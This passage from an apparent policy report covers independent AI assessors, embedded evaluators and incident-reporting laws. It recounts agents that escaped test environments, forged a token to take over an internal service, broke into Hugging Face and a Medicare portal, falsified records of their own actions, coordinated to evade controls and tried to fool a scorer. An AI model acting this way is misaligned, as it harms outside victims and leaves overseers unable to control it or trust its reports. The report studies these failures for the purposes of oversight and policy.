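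Assessors also need permission to publish. Brundage and colleagues note that the public rarely sees the terms of the contracts that give assessors private access. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes a contract that could bar the assessor from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. If Larkspur's contract defined everything the assessor learned on its premises as confidential, Larkspur could block publication of almost any finding without a formal veto.

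### Researchers without a contract

An academic who tests a public model without a contract doesn't need the developer's approval to publish, but may be breaking the developer's terms of use. Those terms commonly forbid attempts to get round safeguards, which is what a red team does. The developer can close the academic's account or threaten to sue.

American law gives researchers limited protection. Since 2022 the Justice Department's policy has been not to prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. The policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and a later administration could change it. It concerns security flaws, so it may not cover a researcher who tests whether a model will help someone make a weapon.

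Brundage and colleagues recommend *safe harbors*, rules that protect good-faith researchers and auditors from legal action if they follow established practices, but SB 53 doesn't include any.

The risk of harm to outsiders makes a safe harbor harder to write. Typing dangerous questions into a chatbot and reporting the answers to the developer endangers hardly anyone, but a researcher who releases a hacking agent onto the internet might damage a hospital. The hospital should be compensated even if the researcher meant well. Brundage and colleagues accept that a safe harbor must not leave a gap in liability. A reasonable rule might prevent developers from punishing researchers for testing a model, while leaving the researchers liable to anyone else they harm.

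### Embedded evaluators

Short visits give assessors little time to study a large company. When METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face attack, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they gave a lot of the analysis to AI agents. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

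In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, with access like an employee's and freedom to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. The White House Accord followed later that month, but its signatories didn't promise employee-level access.

Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports. By October 8, Anthropic's position appeared to have softened.

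On October 15, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic staff may talk to the METR employees as they would to a colleague working on the same risks. METR can publish assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices without approval.

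Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories, including customers' data, legally privileged material and certain details of model architecture. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), METR may tell the public whether it thinks a redaction was justified. This is a useful check, but architecture is an awkward category to exclude because some trade secrets are also important to safety. One example would be a redesign that let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down.

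METR is the only evaluator in the top tier of a three-tier system. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information but can publish freely. Those in the bottom tier, such as SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

Anthropic had earlier named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work directly, and the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. By that standard, Accenture is a poor choice, however good Faculty's staff are.

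OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms.

| Assessor | What it examines | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would notice | It needs OpenAI's attestation, or its own proof, to publish what staff say |
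| METR | Misbehavior during OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | It covers less than METR's own proposal |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | It can't publish results on models used only in-house |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Depending on the work, OpenAI may let assessors see source code, training data, checkpoints and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports, which will list the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavorable.

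The limit on what Apollo can publish from interviews could matter a lot. Suppose a Larkspur engineer told an embedded assessor that the monitoring program covered only four fifths of the model's work. Under Apollo's terms, the assessor could publish this only if Larkspur formally confirmed it or the assessor could prove it independently, perhaps from the job logs. Otherwise the assessor could say only that Larkspur had declined to confirm something and explain how that limited the conclusions. The rule protects the company from gossip, but it also lets the company keep a true statement out of the report if the assessor can't prove it independently.

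Mother Jones, whose publisher is suing OpenAI, reports that OpenAI will choose which staff Apollo can interview and can withhold information for reasons such as security or intellectual property. thezvi thinks the four assessors are good choices and their projects are worth doing, but that the arrangements fall well short of Altman's promise. The engagements are short, the assessors can't read the company's Slack messages, and none is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI has commissioned useful research projects, but METR's role at Anthropic is closer to what both companies promised.

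Employees also have to feel safe talking to assessors. In October OpenAI dismissed three staff members, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, an embedded evaluator will learn less from frightened staff. A contract could list what employees may discuss and protect them from punishment for discussing it.

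### Tests that broke into real systems

Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed in 2026 that models being tested had got into real companies' systems during misconfigured evaluations, some of them run with Irregular. OpenAI had a similar incident in a test involving Irregular.

The basic failure was that Claude models reached the internet from test environments that were supposed to be sealed off, according to Tom's Guide. AISI, by contrast, had allowed internet access on purpose.

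Irregular and AISI bear much of the blame for the cases in which they ran tests with faulty configurations, but developers share responsibility because they supplied models with lowered safeguards without making sure that the testers could contain them. OpenAI attributed the incidents at two of its testing partners to a combination of test configurations, controls and the growing abilities of recent models. Those abilities made the mistakes more serious but don't excuse them, since the tests were meant to find out whether the models had dangerous abilities.

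Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of its unreleased models and, briefly, some internal testing. It resumed the outside evaluations after strengthening its test systems and imposing new requirements on outside testers, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*. The pause was sensible, but during it outsiders couldn't check the hacking ability of the models they most needed to test.

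Testers can take some simple precautions, such as blocking internet access by default and trying to get out of the environment themselves before they put a model in it. They can also give imaginary targets web addresses with endings reserved for testing, which no real site can use. Someone should watch the test as it runs and have the power to stop it. A contract should specify who does each of these jobs, and who warns and compensates any victims if the precautions fail.

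### Leaked secrets and stolen weights

Developers have legitimate reasons to worry about leaks. An assessor who knows how to get past a model's safeguards could help an attacker by being careless with their notes, and one who works with several companies might carry ideas between them. Even limited access can reveal more than it seems to. Charnock and colleagues explain that an assessor who sees the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next word may be able to work out details of its size and architecture.

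Attackers also target assessors. METR had two security incidents earlier in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models in the first and probed METR's public systems for weaknesses in the second. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public material to information that only an isolated group may see.

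Assessors can study a model's weights without taking a copy. In what Casper and colleagues call *de facto white-box* access, the assessor runs any analysis through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's machines. This greatly reduces the risk of theft, so fear of theft is a better reason to ban copying than to refuse white-box access. However, the developer may be able to see what the assessor is testing. *Secure enclaves*, protected areas of a computer, could keep each side's secrets from the other, but Charnock and colleagues say such tools are still cumbersome and too inefficient for very large computations.

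Precautions common in other industries can protect documents. A company can let assessors read the most sensitive papers in a supervised room, give them accounts that expire, and keep a record of which files they open. Nondisclosure agreements add a legal penalty for leaks. These measures take employees' time, but standard terms would spare each company and assessor from negotiating their own, and a liaison at the company could handle requests.

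Two other measures under discussion would have larger drawbacks. Reuters reports that company staff might observe embedded evaluators as they work, and that evaluators embedded at one company might have to stay out of others. An observer would discourage employees from speaking frankly. Barring individuals from working for two developers at once would be reasonable, but METR now has teams or projects at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so barring whole organizations would leave one of those companies without its most experienced assessor.

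## Do serious incidents get reported, and does anyone learn from them?

An assessor with good access can still miss whatever goes wrong after the visit ends. Incident-reporting laws are supposed to ensure that governments learn about such events, but no law clearly required OpenAI to report two break-ins by its agents in 2026. One agent broke into an Australian government website in June, and OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. The public eventually learned about both.

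### How OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to itself

The first signs appeared two months before the attack. OpenAI's technical report of August 26 describes training runs in May in which agents couldn't reach files they needed. The agents began leaving notes for one another in Artifactory, a shared internal service that supplied them with software packages. By May 26, some had used a flaw in the service to reach the internet. Around then, a team at OpenAI noticed the notes and the forbidden internet access.

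On June 26, agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym made themselves administrators of Artifactory. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and staff traced the activity to the test, but the on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents' traffic brought Artifactory down on July 4. Responders found an unauthorized user and other signs of a takeover, rebuilt the service, and let hacking tests resume on July 7.

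The agents were back on the internet by July 8. From July 11 to July 13 they broke into Hugging Face's production systems, where they obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer, to ask whether the attacker had affected OpenAI's data. On July 19 another alert led OpenAI's staff to agents attacking the company's own systems. Staff found credentials for Hugging Face among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and on July 20 they asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the break-in. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, this was how OpenAI found out that it was responsible. OpenAI told the public on July 21.

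### How Australia heard about the Medicare breach

The Australian breach took much longer to become public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November. An OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then hacked into the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, early on June 19, Australian time.

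OpenAI discovered this when it reviewed past agent activity after the Hugging Face attack. Its security team had recorded the breach by August 12. On September 10, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, uses for security tips from the public. OpenAI wrote that the agent had read parts of internal program files and created a small test file. It said it had found no evidence of access to patients' records.

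Services Australia found the email about 36 hours later. It confirmed the flaw on September 15, rated the impact "low" and took the portal offline. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it on September 19. Meanwhile, the agency's head of information security planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without the government's agreement. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on September 24, Australian time, as SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reported.

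| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Event | July 11 to 13 | June 19 |
| OpenAI connects it to its own agents | July 20 | By August 12 |
| OpenAI tells the victim | July 20 | September 10 |
| OpenAI tells a government | Exact date not public | September 10, in the same email |
| Publication | July 16 by Hugging Face, July 21 by OpenAI | September 24 by the prime minister |

For the Hugging Face attack, KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports only that OpenAI said it had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities.

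OpenAI emailed Australia about its agent's breach of a Medicare web portal 83 days after it happened. The company apparently took up to 54 days to notice the breach, then at least 29 more to send the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI took "way too long", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

### Would either incident have counted?

Only two of the four sets of rules were in force. California's SB 53 had applied since January 2026. The AI Act's duty to report serious incidents had applied since August 2025, though the European Commission couldn't enforce it until August 2026. The New York and Illinois laws don't take effect until January 2027. Courts have yet to interpret the definitions, so how they apply to these incidents is mostly a matter of legal judgment.

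Jonathan Snow, deputy director for homeland security at California's emergency office, told legislators on August 10 that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. He was clearly right about three of the four kinds of critical safety incident, because nobody died or was injured and the damage fell far short of what SB 53 defines as a catastrophe.

The fourth kind, deception of the developer, is less clear. The law excludes evaluations designed to provoke such deception. KQED reports that this covers the sort of evaluation OpenAI was running, but ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking. The agents forged an access token to take over Artifactory, and some falsified records of their own actions. A lawyer could reasonably call this deception aimed at getting around OpenAI's controls.

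The lawyer would also have to show that it demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk. Hundreds of agents breaking into a company without human direction is fairly good evidence of that, although they were trying to get a better test score and did limited damage. State officials may not have given the clause much thought. The California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), the background paper for the August hearing, describes the reporting duty as covering death, injury or more than $1 billion in damage, and leaves out deception.

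New York and Illinois use the same definition, so the same argument would arise there.

In Europe, the attack would count as a serious incident only if the theft of code and credentials was serious harm to property, or if the agents infringed rights such as data protection. Both are arguable, and lawyers also disagree about whether the AI Act covers models that escape during testing. One of the two models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already a commercial product, which strengthens the case for reporting. But the agents used a version of it with reduced safeguards, and an unreleased research model did most of the damage.

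The Medicare breach is a weaker case for mandatory reporting under all of these laws. The agent got around the portal's defenses, but there is no public evidence that it deceived OpenAI. The harm was small and happened outside the EU.

| Law | In force? | Hugging Face attack | Report due if it counted | Medicare breach | Report due if it counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Yes | State office says no; deception clause arguable | August 4 | Almost certainly not | August 27 |
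| RAISE Act (New York) | No | Same definition | July 23 | Same definition | August 15 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | No | Same definition | July 23 | Same definition | August 15 |
| AI Act and Code (EU) | Yes | Arguable | July 25 | Probably not | August 17 |

These dates assume that the reporting periods began on July 20 for the Hugging Face incident and August 12 for the Medicare incident, and that the Code's five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches applied. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident publicly before any of the deadlines. It missed every deadline for the Medicare incident, including the latest one, California's, by two weeks.

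The reporting period could also have started earlier. By July 5, OpenAI's staff knew that agents had taken over Artifactory, but that alone would count as a critical safety incident only under a broad reading of the deception clause. Under that reading, a 72-hour rule would have required a report by July 8, three days before the agents reached Hugging Face's production systems, and the report could have prompted questions in time. California's 15-day rule would have allowed OpenAI to wait until July 20, a week after the attack ended.

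### What California and the EU have received

At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan asked Snow whether the state's reporting portal had received anything. He gave no number, according to CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). He said his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on the incidents, and acknowledged that the state knew about them from voluntary public disclosures, not legally required reports. Bauer-Kahan thought those disclosures were probably more helpful than anything SB 53 would produce.

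California may therefore have received no incident reports by then or several. The reports are exempt from the public records law, and the first annual summary isn't due until January 2027. Even a total of zero would be hard to interpret, because so few events qualify. Mission Local reports that Bauer-Kahan said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen says the EU's AI Office has received some incident reports. Their number and content aren't public. In November, the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic for information it would already have had if the reporting system worked.

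### What METR and Redwood added

The most detailed outside account of the Hugging Face attack came from researchers whom OpenAI invited in. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents posted for one another. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, but after the researchers pointed out gaps in the data, it extended the visit to six days and gave them a fuller set of transcripts.

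METR and Redwood's investigation changed the explanation of the attack. OpenAI's technical report describes agents that thought Hugging Face might hold solutions to their tasks. The investigation found that many agents had started cheating because OpenAI had unintentionally given them impossible tasks. Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the "flag", the piece of data that proves a hack has succeeded. But they expected the automated scorer to also check how they got it, a check OpenAI had apparently never built. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it.

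METR's account points to impossible tasks and agents' willingness to tamper with scoring as causes. These could cause trouble even if there were no answers to steal, so a developer who only hid the answers better might not prevent further incidents.

The researchers also found that the agents had organized themselves. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and other agents passed on parts of the work. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the message board joined the attack, and METR describes agents that took part despite recognizing that the attack was outside their task. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained falsified records, all on a small scale, which matters to investigators who rely on a developer's logs.

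OpenAI limited the investigation to events from June 26 to July 13, which excluded the warning signs in May and the attack on its own systems on July 19. It also excluded how it had investigated the incident and what it planned to fix. The researchers didn't see OpenAI's technical report before publication, so they couldn't check it.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the researchers' private report had over 100. METR says the redactions removed nothing else important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise. It also admits that it knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some judgment calls in drafting, but it stands by its conclusions.

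The evidence on what OpenAI's staff knew, and why they let the tests continue, comes mostly from OpenAI. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Mission Local that the researchers had done a good job but hadn't covered the company's "organizational failures". Aviation accident investigators normally examine the airline's decisions as well as the aircraft. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has since argued that independent researchers should lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and should be able to run the models involved and analyze their training data.

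### Whether companies hide incidents or miss them

Developers had disclosed too little before July. Anthropic found three break-ins by its models only when it reviewed 141,000 of its test logs after OpenAI's announcement. Mission Local reports that OpenAI found the Medicare breach in its own review, and that Reuters tied OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers worked against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results.

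These numbers don't show that companies broke reporting laws, since most of the incidents probably fell outside the legal definitions. They also don't show how many incidents companies knew about but didn't disclose. A developer that has announced nothing may have had no incidents, or may never have searched its logs.

Victims can't be relied on to detect incidents themselves. Hugging Face, a technology company, caught the intruder itself, but Services Australia learned about the Medicare breach from OpenAI's email. If OpenAI hadn't reviewed its old runs, that breach might still be unknown. A 72-hour reporting deadline is of little use if it starts 54 days after the incident, so a law that sets a deadline should also require developers to search for incidents, as the EU's Code does.

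Poor detection only partly explains the Hugging Face attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes signs that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on", and the failure to act may have been the more serious problem. Staff saw forbidden internet access in May. On June 27 they traced suspicious activity to the hacking test and let it continue. They had a well-established routine for handling a software flaw, but not for handling agents that cooperate to evade controls. After discovering the takeover of Artifactory on July 5, OpenAI reported the flaw behind it to JFrog, which makes the software, within about a day, but the leaders responsible for incident response didn't grasp the importance of the agents' message board.

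OpenAI says the system it now uses to monitor agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because many agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but it is the company's own estimate. The alert would also have helped only if the person who received it had stopped the test.

The authority that receives a report also has to act on it. Australia took nine days to pass OpenAI's email from a public inbox to the prime minister's office. OpenAI is partly to blame for choosing that inbox. Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister, said the report wasn't timely, complete or properly addressed, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*. But Services Australia also treated the breach as an ordinary, low-impact security flaw, and told the AI Safety Institute only after someone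 in the minister's office asked about it. California's emergency office was still writing its procedures for extreme AI incidents in August, seven months after SB 53 took effect.

### What changed afterwards

Anthropic's review is the clearest case of one company learning from another's incident. Anthropic acted because OpenAI had made the attack public. If OpenAI had only filed a confidential report with California, Anthropic might never have heard about the attack, since SB 53 doesn't require the state to warn other developers.

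The lesson didn't reach everyone in time. Days after OpenAI's announcement, hacking agents in the UK AI Security Institute's own test attacked real targets.

OpenAI made some changes immediately. It shut down ExploitGym, removed Artifactory from the test environment, and on July 25 stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack. In late August it was still planning others, including rules on which kinds of misbehavior staff must escalate and a tool to halt tests across the company. By September, according to news reports, it had also set itself deadlines of six business days for disclosing incidents that were ready to publish and 12 for those needing a minor investigation.

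Governments have mostly responded with proposals. Australia set up a taskforce to look for gaps in its reporting rules and plans to pass an AI safety law in 2027. The Insider reports that officials thought it unlikely OpenAI had broken existing Australian law. In California, State Senator Scott Wiener believes his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the Hugging Face attack. The state's November plan would shorten the reporting deadline to 48 hours, but that wouldn't help with incidents that fall outside the definition.

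The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI wants California's SB 53 to cover models in training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. OpenAI would change the definition of a serious incident to conduct that could get past another organization's security controls and expose its confidential information.

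This definition would clearly cover the Hugging Face incident and probably the Medicare one, where the agent obtained non-public files. It is also easier to apply than a test of "materially increased catastrophic risk". But the agents that took over Artifactory in June were attacking OpenAI's own systems, so OpenAI could argue that no third party was at risk and that it had nothing to report. That takeover was the last clear warning before the attack. A better definition would also cover any case where a model gains unauthorized control of its developer's systems outside a test that permits it.
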